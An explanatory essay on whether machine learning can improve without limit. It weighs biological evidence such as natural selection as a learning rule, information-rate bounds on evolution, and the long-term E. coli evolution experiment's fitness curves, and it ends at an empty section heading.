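# Biological evidence on whether machine learning can scale without bound

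## What unbounded learning would mean and how biology could test it

In machine learning, computer programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. Much of the field's recent progress has come from scaling, which means training larger programs on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about how long this can continue, and both sides appeal to biology. Evolution produced the human brain from single cells with no designer, which suggests that a simple process can keep improving things almost indefinitely, given time. But brains use a lot of energy, neurons are noisy, and most animal lineages have not come close to human abilities, which suggests that learners reach limits. Whether either suggestion applies to machines depends on what "without bound" means and on how facts about organisms could be evidence about computers.

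### How machines and organisms learn

A learning program, or model, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop that starts with random parameters. In each round, the model makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong it was, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters to reduce this score, called the loss. A language model is trained this way on ordinary text by predicting the next word, and the text supplies the right answer. Because a model could memorise its training examples, engineers judge it on a held-out test, made up of examples not used in training.

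Shrinking gains in loss need not mean shrinking gains in ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, Gwern describes a model that learns to predict text one character at a time. With no knowledge, its loss is 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. Later gains are tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference at once. Gwern puts human performance near 0.7 bits and argues that most of what people call understanding lies in the last small reductions in loss.

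Natural selection and development are two biological processes that resemble training. In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness, and often measure it relative to an ancestor or a competitor. Development turns a fertilised egg into an adult, including its brain, and much of an animal's learning happens while it is still developing. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths suggests viewing evolution as a kind of "pre-training" on a larger data set, which gives each newborn useful predispositions before it has seen anything. Machine learning often does the work of both evolution and development in a single step. Comparing a child to an untrained model, or an adult's lifetime of experience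 to a full training run, is therefore misleading.

### Four claims inside "without bound"

One possible meaning of unbounded learning is that performance has no ceiling, so a learner could exceed any given level with some finite amount of data, computing power or time. Whether this is true depends heavily on what one measures. Checkers has a ceiling because a program can solve the game completely, after which no improvement is possible, as Roman Yampolskiy argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Text prediction also has a ceiling because text is partly unpredictable.

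Even a very broad measure of performance has a maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. An idealised agent, AIXI, reaches the highest possible score by weighing every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI, so programs can only approximate it from below, and some provably improve as their computing power grows. On this measure, a machine could therefore keep improving forever without exceeding a fixed maximum.

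A more modest claim is that returns diminish but no ceiling exists. Suppose a learner gains one unit of ability each time its input doubles. Nothing ever stops it. But 20 units take 20 doublings, and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so it needs about a million times its original input. The next 20 units require another millionfold increase on top of that. Now compare an equally imaginary learner with a ceiling of 25 units, which closes a tenth of its remaining gap at each doubling:

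| Input multiplied by | Units gained, no ceiling | Units gained, ceiling at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 16.3 |
| about 1 million | 20 | 22.0 |
| about 1 billion | 30 | 23.9 |

The learner with the ceiling stays ahead until its input has grown more than four-million-fold. Someone who compared the two over a thousandfold range would probably misjudge which one eventually does better. An unbounded learner can improve so slowly that a bounded one looks better for a very long time.

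This is why much of the practical argument is about whether data, chips, energy and money will hold out over the period that matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down, but they stress that each factor is uncertain. At tenfold a year, the learner without a ceiling gets its millionfold input in six years and gains about three units each year. If investment and algorithms stood still and only hardware improved, the same learner would take 34 years to gain the same 20 units.

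People may also mean that no task is out of reach. Taken literally, this is false for both machines and brains. For example, no program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually halt. Genewein and colleagues add that physics limits the speed and energy use of computation, and that experiments nobody can simulate well enough have to run in real time. But the fact that some tasks are impossible doesn't limit what can be achieved on the rest, and they concede that their list of limits does little to settle whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

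None of these four claims implies the singularity hypothesis, which is that progress will speed up. David Thorstad disputes that hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

### What organisms can be evidence of

The simplest use of biology is as an existence proof. A human brain is a physical object that learns languages and does mathematics, so physical objects can do these things. This sets a minimum for what is possible, but no maximum. It also doesn't show how hard such an object is to find, because anyone who asks belongs to a species that evolved intelligence, whether that was nearly inevitable or a freak event.

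Evidence from separate lineages helps with that worry. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* points out that corvids, parrots, elephants, dolphins, cephalopods and non-human primates have reached similar levels of intelligence on distant branches of the tree of life. If that is right, their intelligence is not a fluke. The essay combines this evidence with Joseph Henrich's work on human culture and the scaling laws of language models, and concludes that data fundamentally limits intelligence. The same observation can therefore be read as an existence proof or as evidence of a ceiling, and the list of animals alone is not enough to decide between the two readings.

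Biology can also provide evidence about rates, such as how much fitness a population gains per generation, how much ability a larger brain adds, and how much a child learns in a year. Gwern remarks that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains, which suggests that increasing size without changing the basic design can add a lot of ability. But humans also have language and teaching, and an adult's abilities reflect what earlier generations worked out, so brain size can't explain all of the difference between humans and other primates.

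Evidence of a ceiling is usually a plateau, where a trait stops improving. Plateaus are hard to interpret because they have several possible causes. The trait may be physically unable to improve further, more improvement may do the animal more harm than good, selection may favour something else, or no better variant may be within reach of a few mutations. Only the physical limit comes close to being a ceiling on learning itself, since the others depend on the animal's circumstances. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post on the limits of human cognition, applies this point to people, arguing that in a social species being likeable and drawing on other people's intelligence can be more advantageous than being clever oneself.

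### When a biological limit transfers to machines

Arguments from organisms to computers are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines these as arguments that cite accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists. Similarities are easy to list, though. Brains and neural networks both have units and connections, but some features of brains, such as floating in fluid, support no inference about neural networks.

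Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they extrapolate from rats to people. The paper *Models and mechanisms* examines how such extrapolation can be justified when the animal and the human differ in causally relevant ways and researchers have limited knowledge of the human side. Its answer builds on comparative process tracing, which means comparing the mechanism in the two systems stage by stage, focusing on the stages where they are likely to differ.

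By the same reasoning, a biological limit applies to machine learning only if its cause also acts on machines. To test this, researchers have to find what produces the limit in the organism, then look for that cause, or another with the same effect, in the computer.

Griffiths has done much of this work for human intelligence, which he argues is shaped by three limits. People have limited time, since everything a person learns has to fit into well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, since each person has a single brain of fixed capacity. And they have limited communication, since nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. In *Living Together* (2017), Neil Lawrence puts the rate of communication at about 60 bits a second for a person talking or reading and gigabits a second for a computer, around a hundred million times more. These limits fail the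 test because their causes are missing in machines. Engineers can give a model many lifetimes of experience, add processors, and copy what one machine has learned to another.

Griffiths notes that data is very scarce in particle physics and cosmology, so a machine there has to learn from little, just as a person does. Whether a limit on biological learning also applies to machines can therefore depend on the task as well as on the learner.

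Energy is a harder case because its limits on brains apply only partly to machines. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that if evolution added neurons or sped up signals to make brains smarter, it would soon meet physical limits. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin says in the article that information, noise and energy are linked at the level of thermodynamics. Thermodynamics governs chips too, and Genewein and colleagues list the minimum energy needed to erase information among the limits on any machine. But the level at which energy limits a brain doesn't carry over to machines, because it depends on the chemistry of neurons and on how much food an animal can find, while a data centre can connect to a power station.

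Claims that learning has no limit need as much scrutiny as claims that it has one, and tend to get less. Human knowledge has accumulated far beyond what one brain could discover in a lifetime, but that doesn't show that machine knowledge will do the same. Griffiths traces the human case to teaching, language, writing and the division of labour, which let people get around their individual limits. Machines can pass on knowledge even better, since they can copy whole memories without loss. But human culture also takes in new facts from experiments and failures. A model that trains repeatedly on one fixed body of text takes in none, so it has only part of what made human knowledge accumulate.

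### Positions in the dispute

The optimists' main idea is the scaling hypothesis, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide into a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, a model's error on held-out tests falls as a power law of the computing power used in training, so multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor always shrinks the error by another fixed factor. They cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 across different tasks. At those exponents, halving the error takes about seven times the computing power at the steep end of the range and about 20,000 times at the shallow end. The weak form therefore claims diminishing returns, and it can be tested because it fails if the error stops falling. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting taken alone, because test error matters only if it is connected to what models can do.

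The strong form adds that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this claim cannot be proved wrong, because it never specifies which abilities will appear or when. Some of the suddenness may also come from how the tests are scored. In work they cite, language models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when researchers counted only perfect answers, but gradually when they gave credit for near misses. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. This weakens confident forecasts of either continued improvement or a plateau. The objection that the claim cannot be proved wrong seems fair against the loose wording, but a proponent could answer it by naming an ability and an amount of computing power in advance, which is roughly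 what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend.

Gwern uses the same two labels for a different distinction, which causes confusion. Gwern's strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, training ever larger versions of it is enough to produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020, is that each part of the mind needs its own algorithm, which researchers must invent before they can scale it.

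Others, by contrast, suspect an upper limit on intelligence not far above the human level. *There are no free lunches* answers two arguments for this view. Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. Erik Hoel argues that abilities trade off against one another, so a mind that gains in one respect loses in another, and offers savants as an example. The post replies that among most people mental abilities rise and fall together, which a strict trade-off would not produce. It adds that the known obstacles to a better human brain are things like heat, the width of the birth canal, slow nerve fibres, and neurons so small that they misfire at random. These are causes in the sense of the transfer test, and most of them are specific to animals. Kelly's question is also dated, since Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many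 respects, though not yet general enough. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on the growth of effective compute to determine where it does.

A third group doubts that we can learn much about machines from evolutionary comparisons. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that psychologists can build sound tests for people and other apes because they know roughly what the abilities are for. Apes cooperate and compete, for example, so it makes sense that they track what others are thinking. Language models have no such evolutionary history, so a test that measures something real in an ape may not measure anything in particular in a model. This is a serious problem for claims such as "machines will stop at the level of a chimpanzee", which need a common scale. It is less of a problem for comparisons of causes. An engineer can find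 out whether heat limits a chip in the way it limits a brain without measuring the intelligence of either.

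## Natural selection as a learning rule, and its speed limits

A learner can stop improving because it has reached the limit of its learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes. In evolution, the learning rule is natural selection. Its mathematics overlaps with that of several rules for training machines, so some researchers describe evolution as a kind of learning. But selection gathers information slowly, and most of the causes don't apply to computers.

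### Selection and Bayesian updating

Suppose that 10% of a population of bacteria are type A and the rest are type B, and that in each generation 60% of type A survive to reproduce but only 50% of type B do. After one generation, the survivors of type A make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of the original population and the survivors of type B make up 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so type A's share has grown from 10% to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%.

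Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin is loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is fair. It lands heads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The chance that the coin is loaded rises to 0.06/0.51, as before. Each further head multiplies the odds that the coin is loaded by 1.2, just as each further generation multiplies the ratio of type A to the rest of the population by 1.2. Type A makes up half the population after about 12 generations and 99% after about 37.

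Biologists write the general rule as the replicator equation, x′ = xw/w̄, where x is a type's share of the population, w is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness. This equation has the form of Bayes' rule, with shares in place of probabilities and fitness in place of likelihood. Marc Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Cosma Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), pointed this out independently.

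I would not read too much into the similarity between natural selection and Bayesian updating, and neither did Shalizi, who showed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation and not the reverse. Anything that grows in proportion to its size obeys the same equation. For example, if bank accounts earn different rates of interest, their shares of the total money change this way without any learning.

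The match with Bayesian updating also breaks down in real populations. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that it holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. In a finite population, a single new bacterium of type A has a 40% chance of dying before it reproduces, whereas a Bayesian never loses a good hypothesis by accident. Selection also can't favour a type that doesn't exist yet, because multiplying a share of zero leaves it at zero. New types come from mutation, which occurs regardless of whether the change will help. The mathematics can include mutation only as an extra step, which *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats as a prediction that blurs the probabilities between updates.

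Iacovacci prefers to see each mutant as an experiment with its parent as the control. On this account, the change in a population's average fitness has two parts. Selection contributes the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, and mutation contributes the average effect of new mutations, weighted towards the offspring of fitter parents. The contribution from mutation is usually negative because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. If mutation stopped, selection could improve the population only until the best type already present had taken over and the variance had fallen to zero.

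### Sex and multiplicative weights

Sexual reproduction complicates this because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) argued in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* that selection with sex is equivalent to a well-known learning algorithm, multiplicative weights. The algorithm gives each option a weight, raises or lowers it in proportion to how well the option just performed, and then rescales the weights.

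*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), by the same researchers, gives a short derivation. Let the fitness of each combination of alleles (variants of a gene) be 1 + sΔ, where s is small and Δ lies between −1 and 1. If alleles combine at random, an allele's new share is its old share times (1 + s × its average Δ over all partners), divided by the population's average fitness. This is the multiplicative weights formula, with s as the size of the learning step. Selection therefore favours alleles that work well with many partners.

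Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, give an example with three alleles of one gene and two of another. Averaged over the other gene's two alleles, the three alleles have fitnesses of 0.7, 1.32 and 1.0. In one generation, their shares go from 25%, 25% and 50% to 17.4%, 32.8% and 49.7%.

Meir and Parkes also found a mistake in the original argument, which assumed that alleles stay randomly combined. Selection makes some combinations more common than chance would. They repaired the proof and extended it to strong selection, but concluded that the maximisation credited to sex follows from the process settling down, so it is no special advantage of sex. *Game changing mutation* also argues that Chastain and colleagues did not prove that the process settles down, and that their small-step version of the algorithm does not approximate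 the replicator equation. *Making the most of potential* shows that the algorithm matches the equation exactly when the step is infinitely large. These processes are therefore related, but a guarantee proved for one doesn't automatically hold for the others. The 2012 model also leaves out mutation, so we can't use it to tell whether improvement would continue.

### Climbing a slope without seeing it

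A neural network learns by gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how the error would change if the parameter moved slightly (the slope), then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The rule is new value = old value − γ × slope, where the engineer chooses γ, the learning rate.

For traits that vary continuously, such as height, evolution closely resembles gradient-based learning. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande showed that the change in a population's average traits is approximately Gβ, where β is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness with respect to those averages, and G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022) similarly describes the continuous version of the replicator equation as a gradient flow that raises average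 fitness.

G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits, acts as the learning rate, but no one chooses its value. If tall animals in a population also tend to be heavy for genetic reasons, selection for height increases weight as well. If height has no heritable variation, it doesn't change, however strong the selection is.

Natural selection and machine training also differ in how they find the slope. A training program uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and calculates the slope for every parameter with roughly as much computation as a few predictions. Organisms have no equivalent. An animal that leaves many offspring carries no record of which of its genes helped, so the slope shows up only as differences in reproduction across many individuals. Without backpropagation, an engineer finding the slopes for a billion parameters by changing each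 one in turn would need about a billion trials per step.

### How much information selection can add

If half of all offspring die before they can reproduce, a genotype's share of the population can at most double in a generation, which happens if all its carriers survive. A genotype that starts at 1 in 1,024 then needs at least ten generations to take over. Picking out one of 1,024 equally common alternatives takes ten bits of information, so selection at this death rate adds at most one bit per generation.

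Motoo Kimura made essentially this argument in 1961. He built on J. B. S. Haldane's finding that the number of deaths needed to establish an allele doesn't depend on the strength of selection, since weak selection only spreads the deaths over more generations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with seeing that this number equals the information gained. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects to this measure because, if a gene has only two possible alleles, choosing between them can't create more than one bit. Kimura's formula would give 20 bits for an allele that started at a frequency of one in a million.

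Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar bound that he first published in 1995. He counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour, and puts the maximum at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species whose couples have N offspring. With four offspring per couple, the maximum is one bit, shared across all traits. Realistic rates are much lower. In Worden's example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations and selection adds about 0.03 bits per generation.

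If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees a little over six million years ago and a generation lasted 25 years, there have been about 250,000 generations since. Under the bound of one bit per generation, selection has added at most 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, which is roughly 5,000 words of plain text. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in far more than 250,000 places, but most of the differences spread by chance.

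If the bound is right, a small amount of new design made a very large difference to what the animal could do. Worden goes further and infers that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates, because the human brain's rapid growth took less than 1% of the time animal brains have been evolving. I don't think this follows. The bound limits how much design selection could have added in each period, but the actual amounts could be far lower and need not be proportional to the length of each period.

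David MacKay's 1999 model, which Worden set out to refute, gives a much higher rate for sexual species. Each genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If the bits start at random, fitness varies between individuals by on the order of √G, so removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Recombination then restores the variation by mixing the survivors' genomes, so the next generation can gain as much again. Without sex, the population gains only about one bit per generation. For a genome with 100 million relevant bits, √G is 10,000. At that rate, every bit would be good after roughly 10,000 generations, and the 31-kilobyte limit would not hold.

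Worden's main objection is that fitness doesn't add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and the parts of an eye must fit together. He is surely right about new organs. But many traits depend on many genes with small effects. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) describes this pattern as common in genetic studies. For those traits, MacKay's assumption is much less absurd than Worden suggests. I would treat 31 kilobytes as an estimate that depends on how genes interact, not as a law.

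Hledík and colleagues also prove a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution from what chance alone would produce. Fixing n letters of DNA adds 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. Their bound on the information gained per generation is the population size times the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies between individuals. In sexual populations, the limit doubles if selection acts on both parents. Because the limit grows with population size, it allows far more than one bit in a large population, so it doesn't support the older figure.

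None of these bounds is a ceiling. A lineage that gained one bit per generation forever would exceed any given amount of information.

The speed limits on natural selection don't carry over to gradient descent, because a training step doesn't wait for a genotype to spread through a population. A model that reads a million characters of text at a loss of one bit per character encounters a million bits it failed to predict, four times the human lineage's total under the one-bit bound. One step can use them all to adjust billions of parameters. The comparison is loose, because much of the text is noise the model won't retain, and a bit of text isn't equivalent to a bit of brain design. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, is closer to the biological case. If the only feedback is pass or fail, each attempt yields at most one bit, though a computer can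 make many attempts in the time an animal takes to grow up.

### Keeping information

Selection also has to preserve what it has accumulated, because copying errors keep destroying it. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* gives the chance of copying ℓ letters perfectly as (1 − R)^ℓ, where R is the probability of miscopying each letter. If the best genotype leaves σ times as many offspring as its rivals, it can persist only if σ(1 − R)^ℓ is greater than one, so ℓ must be less than about ln(σ)/R. With a twofold advantage and one error per 10,000 letters, selection can maintain a genome of at most about 6,900 letters. This limit is Manfred Eigen's error threshold. Beyond it, the population drifts away from the best sequence even though that sequence leaves the most offspring.

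This ceiling is fixed for a given copying accuracy, but evolution has raised it by making copying more accurate. Modern cells have elaborate machinery for copying and repairing DNA, and Iacovacci gives a typical mutation rate for the bacterium *E. coli* of one mutation per 1,000 to 10,000 genomes copied.

Short of the threshold, maintenance still has a price. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with one gene, in which the better allele had a 5% advantage and mutation changed an allele with a probability of 0.5% per generation. After 500 generations the population had reached a balance in which selection specified the gene with less than one bit, because mutation and luck kept bringing back the worse allele. They find that selection accumulates and maintains information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many sites. A computer can store a trained model's parameters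 and copy them with practically no errors, so this limit fails the transfer test. (Further training can still overwrite what a model knows, but that is a different cause.)

### Problems that selection can't solve quickly

Selection may be unable to reach some targets even with plenty of time and perfect copying. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated an organism as a function from circumstances to responses. He asked which ideal functions a population can approach if the population size, the number of generations and the experience needed to compare mutants grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For example, doubling the problem might multiply the work by eight, but the work must not double with each added signal.

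Under simple assumptions about the environment, Valiant showed that selection can find rules such as "respond when these three signals are all present". It can't find parity rules, such as "respond when an odd number of these signals is present". A mutant that uses all but one of the right signals does no better than guessing, so selection can't favor partial progress. A learner that can examine individual examples can find the rule with simple algebra, but selection acts only on a total score. Ordinary gradient descent also does poorly on long parity problems.

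This limit applies only to the learning rule itself, because a learning rule can build something that learns by other means. Selection could not have discovered the rule for each parity problem separately, but it produced people, who can solve these problems by counting. Similarly, a neural network trained by gradient descent may write a program to do what its training could not do directly.

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) shows that on some fitness landscapes, which map each possible genotype to its fitness, a population can't quickly reach a local peak, where no single mutation helps. Biologists had usually assumed that it could. Some of these landscapes have a single peak and an uphill path to it from every genotype, but the length of the path that selection follows grows exponentially with the number of genes. On some rugged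 landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

A hard landscape has a peak, so fitness has a ceiling, but a population there keeps finding improvements for longer than any species will last. Continued improvement is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. Kaznatcheev also showed that the benefits of the available mutations on such a landscape must shrink more slowly than exponentially, a pattern that some biologists see in a long-running experiment with bacteria. It is not known how many natural landscapes are hard, since a proof that hard ones exist doesn't show that they are common.

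### Attempts at a common theory

In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues try to derive evolution from the theory of neural networks. They define an organism's loss as proportional to minus the logarithm of its fitness, so raising fitness is the same as lowering loss. They then sort variables by how fast they change, with the environment fastest, bodies and behaviour slower, and genomes slowest. Slow variables store what the system has learned, and fast ones use it to respond. On this view, genes direct the making of proteins for the same reason that a trained network's parameters direct its outputs, and information flows back into the genome only through mutation and selection.

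Vanchurin and colleagues describe evolution as open-ended, but they assume at the start that "there is always something to learn", so their theory isn't evidence that improvement can continue. In their theory, complex learning systems rarely reach local peaks and tend to stall where few of the available changes help, which fits Kaznatcheev's result. So far, the theory mostly redescribes known biology. Vanchurin and colleagues admit that its directly testable implications remain to be worked out, and because they define loss in terms of fitness, no observation could show that selection fails to reduce loss.

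A narrower use of the analogy may be more productive. Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection*, uses small machine learning designs to suggest how cells might detect unusual conditions. One suggestion is that evolution builds chains of simple circuits, each correcting the errors of the one before. Biologists could test this by looking for such chains.

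Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, are pessimistic about current machine learning methods, which they compare to the Modern Synthesis, the 20th-century theory that combined Darwinian selection with genetics. They argue that the Modern Synthesis explains how gene frequencies change but not how development produces organised bodies or why complexity has grown faster and faster. They see matching gaps in neural networks, which overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new and have no internal structure that engineers can readily understand or reuse. In fruit flies, by contrast, a change in gene regulation can produce an eye-like structure on a wing because the program for building an eye already exists as a unit.

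Their shorter paper, *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), adds that gradient descent resembles selection acting on one initial pool of random parameters, with no new variation afterwards. This is a real difference from biological evolution. But their main comparison is between what a theory failed to explain and what machines can't do. The gap in the Modern Synthesis never held back evolution, so finding the same gap in machine learning doesn't show that machines will reach a limit. Erden and Faltings also make a testable prediction that designs based on development should learn new things without losing what they learned before, and they present two such systems. This will matter for scaling if such designs keep that advantage at the size of today's leading models.

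*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) makes the most quantitative comparison, using 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers. In an ablation, engineers remove or change one component of a model and measure the effect on performance, much as geneticists disable a gene. Among the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In Spiro's comparison organisms, 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share of improvements in AI to human foresight, and the similar overall shape of the distributions to the landscape that both processes search.

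I'm not convinced by the explanation of the gap. Engineers often run ablations to show that a component is useful, not to improve the system. The figure also depends on how the experiments were collected. None of the 140 that Spiro gathered by hand was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted. For most of the organisms, he had only summary statistics and generated artificial samples from them. He also states that one measure of shape, 0.65 for AI, falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is above that range. He concedes that software with deliberately introduced errors shows a similar skew, so any system built from parts may produce this shape.

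Still, Spiro makes testable predictions. The share of beneficial changes should rise as AI helps with research, the shape measure should stay between 0.4 and 0.7, and researchers should reinvent certain components as AI enters new fields. He also predicts that the invention of new architectures will slow, because his count of 125 named designs up to 2024 fits a curve that levels off at about 142. That would limit the variety of designs but not their performance, since an existing design can keep improving with more data and computing power.

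## Long-running selection experiments and whether adaptation runs out

Theory does not settle whether a population in a constant environment eventually stops improving. Biologists have been testing this on bacteria since 1988, and maize breeders in Illinois have run a similar test since 1896. Most of these populations have kept improving for far longer than they would have if their gains had simply levelled off. In contrast, the winning speeds of racehorses and greyhounds have barely changed in decades.

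### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026). He founded 12 populations from a single strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and researchers have treated them identically ever since. Every day they move 0.1 ml from each flask into 9.9 ml of fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply until they have used up the glucose, then stop growing until the next transfer. Each transfer carries over 1% of the population, which doubles about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to grow back, so the bacteria go through roughly 2,400 generations a year. They reproduce asexually, so every improvement has to come from a new mutation, and two lineages can't combine their mutations.

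The team also freezes a sample every 500 generations. The bacteria survive freezing, so a researcher can thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. A harmless genetic marker makes one strain's colonies red and the other's white. A researcher mixes the two strains in one flask, then counts the colonies of each colour at the start and at the end. Fitness, w, is the evolved strain's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the evolved bacteria double 7.5 times in a day while the ancestor doubles five times, w is 1.5.

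Jeffrey Barrick now runs the experiment. It spent 7,000 generations in Texas before returning to Michigan State University, where transfers resumed at generation 82,000 on 10 September 2025, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli*. By November the team had frozen samples from generation 82,500. If nothing has interrupted the transfers since, the count in December 2026 is about 85,000. Some populations are behind because contamination forced the team to restart them from frozen samples. When most populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, one of the restarted ones was 2,500 generations behind, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

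### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In six of the populations, nearly two-thirds of the fitness gained over 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000, as Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, calculated. In 1994, Lenski and Michael Travisano had fitted the early data with a hyperbola, a curve that flattens towards a ceiling. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared it with a power law in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013). With t as the number of generations, their best fits to 50,000 generations of data were:

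Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves start at a fitness of 1 and have two adjustable parameters. In the hyperbola, t/(t + 4431) approaches 1 without reaching it, so fitness stays below 1.7007, and half of the total gain occurs by generation 4,431. The power law has no maximum, but its small exponent makes improvement very slow. For fitness to double, 0.00515t + 1 must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.095), or about 1,500.

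| Generation | Fitness under the hyperbola | Fitness under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 82,500 | 1.665 | 1.777 |
| 1 million | 1.698 | 2.252 |
| 2.5 billion | 1.701 | 4.74 |

Between generations 5,000 and 50,000, the curves never differ by more than about 3%, and the curve with the ceiling is higher until roughly generation 28,000. Good and Desai estimate that a typical fitness measurement also has an error of about 3%, so the difference is hard to detect without many measurements.

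Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski therefore tested how well each curve could predict data it had not been fitted to. They fitted both curves to an early stretch, such as the first 20,000 generations, and compared the extrapolations with the later measurements. The hyperbola consistently underestimated later fitness, while the power law's predictions were close to the measured values.

Lenski and colleagues then extended the test to 60,000 generations, using the curves already fitted to the first 50,000. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor. Because this strain was more evenly matched, they could run each competition for three days and measure small differences more precisely. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%.

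This is strong evidence against the hyperbola and fairly good evidence for the power law, although the power law's prediction was also too low. All nine populations improved, and the gain in the second 10,000 generations (2.7%) was no smaller than in the first (2.4%). However, the power law implies that the gain should shrink by only 0.4 percentage points between those intervals, and the experiment was too noisy to detect so small a change.

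Lenski and colleagues argue that adaptation may continue indefinitely, or at least for a long time. They note that extending the power law by millions of generations does not quickly lead to absurd results, because it gives growth rates that some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions. As the last row of the table shows, the bacteria would still be less than five times as fit as their ancestor after 2.5 billion generations, which would take about a million years at the present rate of transfers.

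### Where the power law comes from

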